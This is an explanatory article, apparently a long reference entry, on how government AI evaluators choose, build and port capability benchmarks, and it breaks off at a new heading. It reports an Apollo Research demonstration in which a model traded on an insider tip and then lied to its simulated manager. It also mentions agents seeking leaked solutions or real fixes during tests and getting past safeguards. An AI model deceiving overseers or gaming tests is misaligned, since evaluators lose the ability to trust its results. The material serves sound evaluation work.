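# How a government AI evaluator assembles its tests: adopting public benchmarks and building private ones

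## What government evaluators do and the tests they use

A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests advanced AI models, mainly for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a chemical or biological weapon. Its staff give a model a set of tasks, score its responses and report the findings to officials and often to the company that built the model. The evaluator uses some tasks that universities and companies publish online for anyone to download, and writes others that it shows to almost nobody. Using both kinds causes much of the difficulty of the work and much of the disagreement over how far to trust the results.

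### The institutions

The British government launched the first such body, the AI Safety Institute, at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It placed the institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The abbreviation UK AISI covers both names. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, reported that it had tested 16 models in its first twelve months.

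The American body has had three names. It sits in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce, and began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. That autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Compton's (2026) *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, the order directs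 federal agencies to use "SI" in official communications, so "SI" in a recent NIST document means AI.

The two bodies have overlapping but different remits. CAISSI focuses on national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. It covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, compares American and foreign systems, and looks for backdoors in the foreign ones. AISI, the British body, started with a wider agenda. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) covers misuse by criminals and hostile states, effects on society, systems that act on their own, and the strength of the safeguards that developers build in.

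The US and UK evaluators have very different budgets. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). This is consistent with DSIT (2025), which planned £66 million for UK AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million (roughly $80 million) a year after that until 2029/30. In October 2026 the UK government promised the institute a further £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), which will widen the gap unless the US spends more too. The US centre also had no permanent director when the Associated Press story appeared, and members of Congress had been asking since August why it had stopped publishing its reports on particular models.

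Funding matters because tests are expensive to make. Ilott and Leung estimate that the first British suites took thousands of hours of labour, and each new generation of models requires harder tasks.

These two evaluators and their counterparts in other countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, which covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best and keeping records. It builds on a NIST draft from earlier that year.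 *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the NIST notice that accompanied the draft, acknowledged that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge.

Some members also test together. In July 2026 the British and American bodies published a joint study of a Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One of its tests measured how often a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

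### How evaluators get hold of models

An evaluator largely depends on the developer's consent to test a model before its release. In May 2026, CAISI signed voluntary agreements for such access with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. A June 2026 executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and it expressly creates no licensing requirement.

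UK AISI took a similar position from the start. In 2024 it described itself as a secondary check and not a regulator, and left release decisions to the companies. Ilott and Leung added that its tests are not "government safety certificates". Calls for firmer rules have since grown, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute's position among them as delicate.

Open-weight models are an exception. Their developers publish the files that make up the model, so an evaluator can download and test one without asking permission. NIST lists several American assessments of such models, including one of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

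When an evaluator needs a company's consent to test a model, the company's terms affect both the tests and their timing. The company may decide how long the evaluator has the model, whose computers it runs on and whether its safeguards are on. An evaluator that presses too hard for better terms risks losing access.

### What a test consists of

Ilott and Leung use the term "evaluation suite" for the set of tests that an evaluator keeps ready for a new model, because "there is no one test which is the test". A suite combines several methods. In red-teaming, experts spend time trying to get dangerous help from a model or to break its safeguards. In a human uplift study, which resembles a drug trial, some people attempt a task with AI and others without it, and the researchers measure the difference. NIST was still seeking comments on how to run such studies when it published *Towards Best Practices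 for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) in late November 2026. Both methods are slow. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is quicker because a computer can put hundreds of questions to a model. The results give a first indication of the model's abilities, so experts know what to examine more closely.

Any automated test has four parts: the tasks, the model, the scoring rule and the logs. For example, in an early test of career advice, Britain's AISI wrote profiles of imaginary teenagers with various school interests, hobbies and personalities, then made versions that differed only in the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. Those profiles were the tasks. The model played the part of a friend who recommends a career. The scoring rule compared how often the model recommended each career to the different versions of one teenager. For a teenager who liked French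 and history and had affluent parents, the model proposed diplomat 93% of the time and historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it proposed diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

Most benchmarks are scored by counting the answers that match an answer key. When UK AISI put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models from 2021 to 2023, accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. Errors in the key distort such scores. If ten of the 101 official answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 90%.

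The model may work alone, as a chatbot does, or inside a scaffold, which is software that makes it an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated attempts. For a demonstration at the 2023 summit, the safety lab Apollo Research put a model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio. The scaffold let it trade, send emails and write in a private notepad. A simulated colleague passed it an insider tip, and the model traded on the tip 70% of the time. When its simulated manager asked whether it had inside information, the model frequently said no.

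Logs record everything that happened in a run: the prompts, the replies, each use of a tool and what the tool returned. In the trading demonstration, a list of trades would have shown that the model bought the shares, but only the notepad showed it reasoning that it had better not admit why. Logs also let an evaluator find out things a percentage score doesn't show, such as that a model failed because a tool crashed, or that it passed by a trick the test's makers had not foreseen.

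### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into prompts, tools and settings to get the best performance a model is capable of. A model that completes a task has shown that it can do it, unless it had seen the answer before, but a model that fails does not necessarily lack the ability. The instructions may have been unclear, the scaffold may have lacked a tool, or the evaluator may have ended the attempt too soon. A patient attacker could fix these problems, so weak elicitation in tests of dangerous abilities makes a model look safer than it is.

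Evaluators run some tasks, read the logs, fix whatever got in the model's way and run the tasks again. Often the obstacle is refusals, because developers train their models to turn down dangerous requests. If a model refuses many of the questions in a chemistry test, its score reflects that training more than its knowledge of chemistry. For this reason, developers frequently give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. An evaluator without access to such models has to get past the safeguards first. In 2023, UK AISI and the company Faculty AI did so immediately with basic prompts and in a couple of hours with more elaborate methods, though those results may not hold for newer models.

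Elicitation makes results harder to compare. Two evaluators can run identical tasks on the same model and publish different scores because they allowed it different amounts of time to reason, even though neither made a mistake. Under the NAAIMES guidance, evaluators therefore have to align their settings and scoring criteria before they compare results. Elicitation also has no natural end point. An evaluator stops when more work brings no further gains or when time runs out, which is often the reason with a borrowed model.

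### Four levels of secrecy

Tests also differ in who knows their contents. We can sort them into four levels, although a test does not always stay at the level its makers chose.

| Level | Who can see the tasks | Who can rerun the test | Who could train a model on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Anyone who can use the model | Any developer, on purpose or by accident |
| Semi-private | The test's owner and a few outside parties, such as companies that host models | The owner, and anyone the owner admits | The outside parties that have received the tasks |
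| Private | The evaluator and named partners | The evaluator and those partners | Nobody else, barring a leak |
| Classified | People with a security clearance and a need to know | The same people, on approved systems | Nobody outside that circle, barring a leak |

A public benchmark is a test whose tasks, and usually answers, anyone can download. Governments publish benchmarks as well as use them. In 2024, UK AISI released dozens of evaluations for Inspect, its open-source software for running tests. The weakness of public tests is contamination, which occurs when test tasks or answers get into a model's training data and inflate its score. This can happen without anyone cheating, because developers collect text from the web in bulk and the test may be in it.

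A semi-private set consists of unpublished tasks that some outsiders may have seen. The usual reason is that most leading models run only on the computers of their developer or a cloud company, so the questions have to be sent there. The host then has a copy of the questions, though generally not of the answers. It may have promised not to keep or use the questions, and the owner of the test has to rely on that promise.

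Only the evaluator and its named partners know the tasks and answers in a private evaluation. AISI said in 2024 that it kept the details of its methods confidential because a developer who knew them could manipulate the result. NIST has moved the same way in some of its other work. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models on exclusive data. But a private test can become semi-private the first time someone runs it on a developer's servers. The evaluator can avoid this problem with open-weight models by running them on its own machines.

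Officials who disclose a classified test may go to prison, whereas an evaluator can publish a test that is merely private whenever it likes. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, but its agreements with developers also allow testing in classified environments. The order of June 2026 set up a separate classified process for measuring cyber capabilities.

These levels describe only the tasks. An evaluator can keep its questions secret and still publish how it chose them, how it scored the answers and how well the model did. In a paper that AISI summarises, the Canadian institute similarly recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose and method clearly but withhold details that would help an attacker or contaminate later models.

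The choice between levels is a tradeoff between secrecy and openness and reproducibility. Public tasks let a university group with a modest budget rerun the test, find mistakes in its answer key and dispute the score. But the next model may have trained on those tasks, and when the subject is weapons, the questions alone may teach a reader something dangerous. Keeping the tasks secret makes a high score less likely to come from memory and keeps dangerous material from the public, but outsiders then have to take the evaluator's word that the questions were sensible, the answers right and the elicitation thorough.

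## Choosing which tests to adopt and which to build

An evaluator has to know what it wants to find out before it can choose between a public and a private test. UK AISI therefore starts from risk models, which describe paths by which an AI system could lead to serious harm. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains how the institute derives tests from these paths.

### From a path to harm to a list of tests

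Suppose the harm is a criminal gang paralysing a company's computers and demanding a ransom. The gang needs a flaw in software the company uses and a program that exploits it. The gang then has to get from the first computer to the important ones, ideally without being detected. At each step, the evaluator asks whether a model could supply a skill the gang lacks. If it could, that skill needs a test.

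The risk model also affects how the evaluator writes the test. If the likely attacker is a beginner, a prompt full of expert vocabulary would measure the wrong thing, so UK AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems. When a capability is too dangerous to test directly, the evaluator uses a proxy, a safer task that needs similar skills, and asks specialists whether it is similar enough.

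UK AISI also wants to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that should trigger action to reduce the risk. Ideally, it would decide in advance which test results count as crossing each threshold. This work had only just begun when the institute described it.

A test suite with gaps can mislead evaluators, because a model's skill in one part of a field poorly predicts its skill in another. UK AISI found that performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity. Scores that CAISI published in December 2025, with its evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, show the same pattern. On CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 66.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 65.6%. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and Opus 4 scored 46.9%. An evaluator that ran only CVE-Bench would have missed GPT-5's large lead on Cybench.

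The choice of tests can change the overall verdict too. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its report, its V4 Pro model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran its own suite and found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to the suite beforehand, so it did not pick tests after seeing the scores, though the suite could still happen to favour some models.

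### Three tiers of testing

Thorough tests of every capability would take far longer than an evaluator has before a release. UK AISI's pilot approach was to test broadly first and go deeper only where the results looked worrying. It had three tiers:

1. Light tests are automated. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and cover many areas with low accuracy.
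2. Standard tests follow when the light ones suggest that a model has overtaken its predecessors in an area of concern. Staff adapt prompts and tools to the model by hand, devise new attacks and study individual successes and failures. This takes one to two weeks.
3. Elevated tests are for large jumps in capability or worrying standard results. They involve full red-teaming by experts, sometimes with human uplift studies, and can take several weeks.

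Public benchmarks work best as light tests because they are quick to run. Older models often already have scores on them, so a jump in capability is easy to spot.

The institute called the scheme a work in progress. Its weakness is that if a light test misses a capability, perhaps because of poor elicitation, nobody looks further. It was still unclear how well the results of one tier predict those of the next. Until that is known, a screening test should probably err on the side of flagging a capability, because a false alarm adds a week or two of work, while a miss could leave a dangerous ability unexamined.

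Running the three tiers one after another would probably take longer than the 30 days of early access that the American order of June 2026 proposes. An evaluator with that little time would have to start some of the expert work before the automated results came in.

### What makes a public benchmark worth adopting

The first step for most evaluators is a survey of existing benchmarks, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). One place to look is Inspect Evals, an open collection of community-contributed benchmarks written for UK AISI's Inspect software. It held more than 70 tests by mid-2025. Three people who work on it, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, published some of the criteria they use to choose additions:

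- Other researchers have cited the benchmark.
- It comes from a major laboratory or an academic group.
- It is hard for leading models and separates them.
- It sets tasks for agents in preference to simple questions.
- It has a clear scope and a method that others can verify.
- Comparable results already exist.

They also give priority to the areas that their collection covers least.

A much-cited test from a credible source is less likely to be sloppy, because other researchers have had a chance to find its mistakes. But a much-cited test has usually been online for longer, so it is more likely to have leaked. For example, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports that AI companies use Cybench widely, and CAISI has found agents searching for Cybench solutions and walkthroughs during a test.

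The difficulty criterion keeps out tests that no longer separate the leading models. In CAISI's December 2025 figures, seven models scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, but between 26.7% and 66.7% on CVE-Bench. The MMLU-Pro scores are so close that they give very little indication of which model is better. However, moving to a newer, harder test makes it somewhat harder to compare new models with older ones, because fewer of the older models have been tested on it.

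Agent tasks help an evaluator avoid mistaking knowledge for skill, since a model may answer questions about hacking and still be unable to hack anything. They cost more to run than questions, and agent benchmarks often contain few tasks, as Abbas and colleagues note, which makes their scores more subject to chance. For pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error of a score (the typical size of the error from chance) is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of such tasks the model would solve in the long run and n is the number of tasks. For a model that would solve half of them, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with 30 tasks and about 3 with 285.

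Without a clear scope, nobody can tell what a score of 60% means. Existing results let the evaluator check that its own copy of a test works properly. Giving priority to neglected areas keeps the collection from filling up with tests similar to those it already has. This priority conflicts with the preference for established tests, because the few tests in neglected areas tend to be new.

Official guidance covers similar ground but gives more weight to whether a test measures the right thing. The NAAIMES guidance is based on a draft that NIST released in January 2026, AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The draft's three parts cover setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. The NAAIMES guidance adds a checklist for selection. Evaluators should define the ability they want to measure before they choose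 a benchmark, and say what the definition leaves out. They should then write down what each candidate is claimed to measure and, where possible, read some of the questions themselves.

Evaluators should next check how the test relates to the risk. A benchmark may measure the relevant ability directly, measure something related, or predict a real-world outcome. If it measures only something related, evaluators need evidence for the connection, which can come from risk models and specialists. They should also look for varied questions, because a model can do well by handling a quirk that all the questions share.

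The guidance also warns that evaluators who decide to automate marking tend to choose abilities that a computer can mark. Whether a program crashes is easier to score than whether a model gave a beginner good advice, but the advice may matter more. Evaluators should therefore compare automated scores with human judgements on a sample of answers.

Some readers of the NIST draft wanted more attention to consistency. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) cited research on the reliability of AI agents, which an average score can hide. How much consistency matters depends on the risk model. A company that relies on an agent needs it to work nearly every time, whereas an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

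### Adopting, commissioning or building

If a suitable public benchmark exists, adopting it is the cheapest and fastest option, but the evaluator cannot keep the test secret. Carnegie Mellon researchers published ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, in May 2026, and CAISI was reporting results from its own version within about two months. The university was already a CAISI partner, which may have helped. Adopting a public benchmark also lets the evaluator compare its scores with other people's. *BetterBench* (2024) defines a benchmark partly as something a research community has adopted as a shared basis for comparison.

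Building a test gives the evaluator control over its content and lets it use sensitive information about how attackers work. CAISI chairs a task force called TRAINS to bring in this kind of expertise, with members from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments responsible for defence, energy and homeland security. But building a test is slow and expensive, and there are no scores from other evaluators to compare with. UK AISI periodically runs its suites on publicly available models to get scores for comparison.

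There is also less published advice on building tests than on adopting them. The NAAIMES guidance does not cover building. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the August 2026 release of a draft four-stage method for organisations that want to develop their own assessments.

An evaluator can also commission tests from specialists. This saves staff time, and the tests can stay private, but the contractor knows their content and may have interests of its own. In February 2025 the US centre, then called US AISI, agreed to develop tests jointly with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. Scale AI would run the tests, and developers of any size could use them and choose whether to share their results with the government, so a developer could withhold a bad result. Scale AI argued that in-house testing would be "costly and time-consuming"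 for governments and unlikely to meet demand. That may be right, but the company stood to gain from the argument.

The partnership continued after the centre changed its name. In March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed Scale among the organisations whose agreements give CAISI access to private benchmarks or data. Yet the centre kept building its own tests, and it hasn't credited any test to the joint work in its published assessments. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses old results from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that Scale made with the Center for AI Safety, but that test already existed when the two announced their agreement.

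Some options fall between adopting a public benchmark and building a private one. NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme lets outside providers submit the unpublished datasets it uses, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bordoloi, 2026). CAISI has also made benchmarks out of existing competitions, such as its SMT 2025 test of 58 problems based on the Stanford Math Tournament. This is much quicker than writing new problems, but CAISI's versions are public.

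### CAISI's suite of September 2025

CAISI's first big evaluation of DeepSeek shows how one evaluator combined these options. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre ran three DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. Thirteen of the 19 measured performance, including at least these eleven public ones:

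- Cybersecurity: Cybench and CVE-Bench
- Software engineering: SWE-bench Verified and Breakpoint
- Science and knowledge: MMLU-Pro, MMMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam
- Mathematics: SMT 2025, PUMaC 2024 and OTIS-AIME 2025

CAISI did more of the work itself on the remaining benchmarks, which covered areas such as security and censorship. It used the public AgentDojo framework to test whether attackers could hijack an agent. It wrote its own test of Chinese Communist Party censorship because no standard one existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025).

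Seven of the eleven public tests cover knowledge or mathematics and only two cover cybersecurity, although CAISI's main concern is national security. This is probably because knowledge and mathematics tests are plentiful and easy to mark. By July 2026, CAISI listed six of the eleven as historical, including both cybersecurity tests. It kept the three mathematics tests even though they were due for replacement under the difficulty criterion, since all five models in its main comparison scored at least 95% on each.

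### A coverage table for cyber capability

CAISI needed new cybersecurity tests after Cybench and CVE-Bench were retired, and *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) was one of those it adopted. Its 41 tasks are built from flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. All the flaws date from 2024 or later and already have a fix. The model receives the source code, the fix and a short description of the flaw. These show where the flaw is, and the model has to work out how to exploit it. It gets 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns because a limit on time or money would penalise models whose providers are slow or expensive.

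Many earlier tests counted an attack as successful if the program crashed. A crash is a long way from control of someone's computer, so ExploitBench has 16 separate goals in five stages:

1. Run the faulty code (two goals).
2. Trigger the flaw, for example with a crash that the fixed version does not have (three goals).
3. Gain control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a sealed-off area meant to contain attacks (four goals).
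4. Read and change memory outside the sandbox (five goals).
5. Take over the program and run the attacker's own code (two goals).

Software checks whether each goal is met, without an AI judge. For instance, to test whether an attack can read memory outside the sandbox, the grader puts a random number there and checks whether the attack retrieves it. The number changes every time, so a model can't pass by printing an answer it saw before.

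Eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes, but only GPT-5.5 got out of the sandbox, and only on one flaw. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. Without the stages after the crash, the test would have missed most of this difference.

ExploitBench meets most of the Inspect Evals criteria, but CAISI adopted it before it had time to collect many citations. Contamination is also a risk, because Lee and Brumley published the code and the full transcripts of the public models' attempts online, and later models may train on both.

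It also covers only one step of the ransom attack. Two other public tests cover neighbouring steps. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) has 344 tasks in which agents hunt for flaws in V8, Firefox's equivalent engine and the Linux kernel. Its test runs turned up three vulnerabilities and earned a $20,000 bounty from Google, which is good evidence that the tasks resemble real work. AutoPenBench tests whether agents can break into systems in the way that hired security testers do. CAISI's own public test, CTF-Archive, has 285 hacking puzzles from an Arizona State University platform. Together they give the following coverage:

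| What the attacker needs | Public test | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| General hacking skills | CTF-Archive | Realistic targets, since the tasks are puzzles |
| Finding a flaw | *SEC-bench Pro* | Software other than two browser engines and the Linux kernel |
| Turning a known flaw into an attack | ExploitBench | Software other than V8 |
| Breaking into a system | AutoPenBench | Proof that the model can continue across a whole company network |
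| Crossing a company network | None of these | A long simulated attack |
| Avoiding active defenders | None of these | A network with people or software fighting back |
| Guiding a beginner through an attack | None of these | A study with human participants |

Other public tests may fill parts of the last three rows, but those are the rows where an evaluator is most likely to have to do its own work. For the company network, the British and American bodies have used a private simulation called The Last Ones. According to NIST, it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it does not fill the next row. The beginner row needs a human uplift study, because a benchmark measures what the model can do alone. UK AISI reserves those studies for its most intensive tier, so that row may stay empty for most models.

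## Bringing a public benchmark into the suite

A public benchmark rarely runs straight away on an evaluator's systems, because its makers wrote the code for their own experiments. Onboarding means porting the test to the evaluator's software, checking that it gives correct scores and taking over its upkeep. Apollo Research writes in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that porting its tests to its partners' software was "quite painful". If evaluators share the same software, each benchmark needs porting only once.

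### Inspect and Inspect Evals

UK AISI released Inspect in May 2024 to provide such common software. A test written for Inspect has at least three parts. The dataset holds the questions and usually the answers. The solver, which can be a single prompt or an agent scaffold, gets a response from the model. The scorer grades the response. In an example from AISI, the dataset is a file of questions about computer security, the solver prompts the model to reason step by step before it answers, and the scorer uses a second model to judge whether the answer is factually right.

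Agent tests also need a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model's commands run. AISI points out that these commands come directly from the model under test. An agent that attacks a practice server must therefore not be able to reach a real one.

Because the parts are separate, an evaluator can change the model or the scaffold without changing the questions. AISI says Inspect works with more than 20 model providers.

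The companion collection, Inspect Evals, began in 2024 with dozens of tests. UK AISI built it with two nonprofits, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that it was created because organisations kept private versions of the same benchmarks, so they duplicated each other's work and missed out on peer review. By May 2026 the collection had more than 120 benchmarks, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. They run as more than 200 separate tests because some benchmarks have several parts. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection and released version 0.30.0 on 23 November 2026 (Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*).

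The duplication continues despite sharing. The current registry, AISI's *Evals*, also includes tests from a second collection, Inspect Harbor, and some benchmarks appear twice. SWE-bench Verified has two ports, each with 500 tasks. Frontier-CS, a set of open-ended computer science problems, has 238 problems in one port and 172 in the other, which leaves out the research problems. An evaluator that reports a Frontier-CS score therefore needs to say which port it used.

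Inspect is only part of what an evaluator needs. On 18 June 2026, UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of its systems. AISI divides them into five layers:

1. Evaluate is the testing framework, which includes Inspect.
2. Isolate covers sandboxes, with stricter containment for riskier tests.
3. Connect sits between researchers and model providers, so that the organisation can audit calls to models and control their cost.
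4. Run is the platform a researcher works on, with its machines, data and computing power.
5. Scale provides supercomputers to host the largest open-weight models.

Onboarding mostly takes place in the first two layers. But an evaluator that hosts a model itself can also make mistakes in the fifth layer, which could lower the model's scores on every test.

### Reading, planning and porting

The maintainers of Inspect Evals have published much of their onboarding procedure. It starts with the benchmark's paper and its reference code, the program its makers used to get their results. Abbas and colleagues found that papers often omit settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and that some reference code has bugs. Evaluators must then choose between keeping a bug, which reproduces the published scores, and fixing it, which improves the test but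 makes new scores harder to compare with the published ones.

At this stage, the person porting the benchmark also asks who labelled the data, what its licence allows, and whether models have probably trained on it. Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* also covers what score random guessing would earn. On multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing earns 25%, so a score of 30% shows very little.

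The next step is to write a plan. Abbas and colleagues organised volunteers into five-week groups, in which one project manager oversaw five to ten engineers. Before writing code, each volunteer produced a Benchmark Development Plan that set out the scope, the method, the scoring and how they would verify the port. The manager and a fellow volunteer reviewed the plan, because catching a misreading of the paper at that stage takes less work than catching it in finished code.

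SWE-bench Verified shows what porting a benchmark involves. Its dataset has 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The solver gives the model a copy of the project's code, the report, and tools for running commands and editing files. The scorer then runs the project's own tests on the changed code. Each task needs a sandbox with the versions of other software the project relied on at the time.

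Even a careful port may not run every task. The research organisation Epoch AI explains in *SWE-bench Verified* that it excludes 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems. Some need network access, and others require software that conflicts with the project's code. Epoch AI also deletes each project's history after the problem report, because that history contains the human solution. And it tells the model not to modify the tests. Without that instruction, a model might rename a function as part of a sensible fix and fail because the original tests still use the old name.

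The porter then pins the versions by recording which copy of the dataset, code and supporting software the test uses. A benchmark's makers may correct or delete questions after publication. If the port always downloads the latest copy, scores from March and September may come from different tests. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends using a commit identifier, a code that refers to one fixed state of the files.

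### Testing the port and reading the logs

A porter can find many faults before paying for a full run. Unit tests check each tool and the scorer on known inputs, including odd ones such as blank answers. A gold solver is a script that submits the official answer to every question. If it scores less than 100%, the port or the official answers contain a fault. The porter can also run five questions on a cheap model to check that everything works from start to finish. The porter can then give a capable model some tasks to check that the time and turn limits are high enough.

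Scorers that use an AI judge need another check, because the judge may apply different standards from human experts. Inspect Evals suggests starting with 50 to 100 human ratings, which the porter uses to correct the judge's scores. Ordinary error bars do not cover this problem because they reflect only chance in the sample, and a judge that consistently scores too high would still do so on a larger sample.

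After these checks, the porter runs leading models on the benchmark and compares the scores with published ones. Abbas and colleagues asked for the whole dataset where possible, but because of cost, volunteers often ran only a random subset, up to a maximum of $100 or 10–20% of the data. Later instructions in Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, for the reports that accompany new ports, set a lower budget of $5 per model and call for at least 20 questions and three models from at least two providers.

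The porter also has to read the logs, because a pass rate can conceal software bugs, as UK AISI staff warn in AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Inspect Evals provides AI-based scanners that search logs for four problems:

- The run failed for an outside reason, such as a network fault or a missing program.
- The answer was right but in the wrong format.
- The model refused on ethical or safety grounds.
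- The model passed by a trick.

Evaluators need to check passes as well as failures, because CAISI found that in some of the passing runs in its own SWE-bench Verified logs, the model had looked up the real fix.

The maintainers accept an error rate of up to 10% and prefer 5% or less. The 10% limit seems too lenient. If faults outside the model spoil 10% of the runs, and the model would have solved 70% of those tasks, its score falls by 7 percentage points. That is a larger difference than the maintainers allow between a port's score and published results.

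### The 5% rule

In the procedure that Abbas and colleagues describe, a port's results should be within 5% of the reference results. Larger differences require investigation and are fairly common because of the missing settings. The rule is sensible, but the subsets are often too small to apply it to.

Suppose a model's true score on a benchmark is 70% and the person porting it runs 100 questions. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about plus or minus 9 points (1.96 standard errors). Even a perfect port would miss the true score by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time. A port with a bug that lowers the model's expected score by 10 points would still land within 5 points of the true score about one time in six.

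To narrow the interval to plus or minus 5 points, the porter needs 0.7 × 0.3 × (1.96 / 0.05)² questions, or about 323. A subset of 10–20% of SWE-bench Verified has only 50 to 100 questions. With the minimum of 20, the interval is plus or minus 20 points, so the run can reveal a broken port but not a slightly faulty one.

The figure of 323 also assumes that the published score is exact. If that score came from a run of the same size on different questions, each run would need about twice as many questions. The problem is worse for very small benchmarks. RExBench, which tests whether agents can extend existing AI research, has two tasks in its Inspect Harbor port. On one of them, agents scored 100% on the port and 67% on the original over three runs each, a gap that one failed run could produce.

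If the benchmark's makers have published the result for each question, the porter can do a better check by running the same model on some of those questions and comparing the results. Both scores then cover the same questions, so an unusually easy or hard subset can't explain a difference between them. The questions with different results are good places to look for bugs.

### How often to repeat each question

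A model often gives different answers to the same question, so its score also depends on chance. Asking each question several times reduces this error, but not the error that comes from which questions happen to be in the test.

Abbas and colleagues choose the number of repeats, K, with a rule from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024):

E[σ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

E[σ²], on the left, is the average variance of a model's scores on a single question, which measures how inconsistent the model is. Var(x̄), on the right, is the variance between questions in the model's average score, which measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. Once the left side is much smaller than (≪) the right, further repeats bring little benefit. The maintainers estimate both quantities by running 100 random questions ten times each.

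For example, a model might solve half of the questions 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Its true score would be 70%, with E[σ²] = 0.17 and Var(x̄) = 0.04. The table shows the 95% margins of error for 100 questions with repeats, and for the same number of answers spread over different questions.

| Repeats of 100 questions | Total answers | Margin with repeats | Margin with all-different questions |
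|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | ±9.0 points | ±9.0 points |
| 4 | 400 | ±5.6 points | ±4.5 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | ±4.7 points | ±2.8 points |
| 20 | 2,000 | ±4.3 points | ±2.0 points |

New questions are always at least as useful as repeats, so it makes sense to repeat questions mainly when a benchmark has no new ones left. Repeats are useless if the model is perfectly consistent. For example, if it always solves 70% of the questions and never solves the rest, the margin of error for 100 questions stays at 9 points however many times the evaluator runs them.

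Evaluators can easily miscalculate the margin of error when they repeat questions. An evaluator that treats ten answers to each of 100 questions as 1,000 independent answers would report ±2.8 points in this example, when the correct figure is ±4.7. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that corrects for this. Such mistakes are apparently common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors from typical test software are 40–60% too small.

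### Comparing two models

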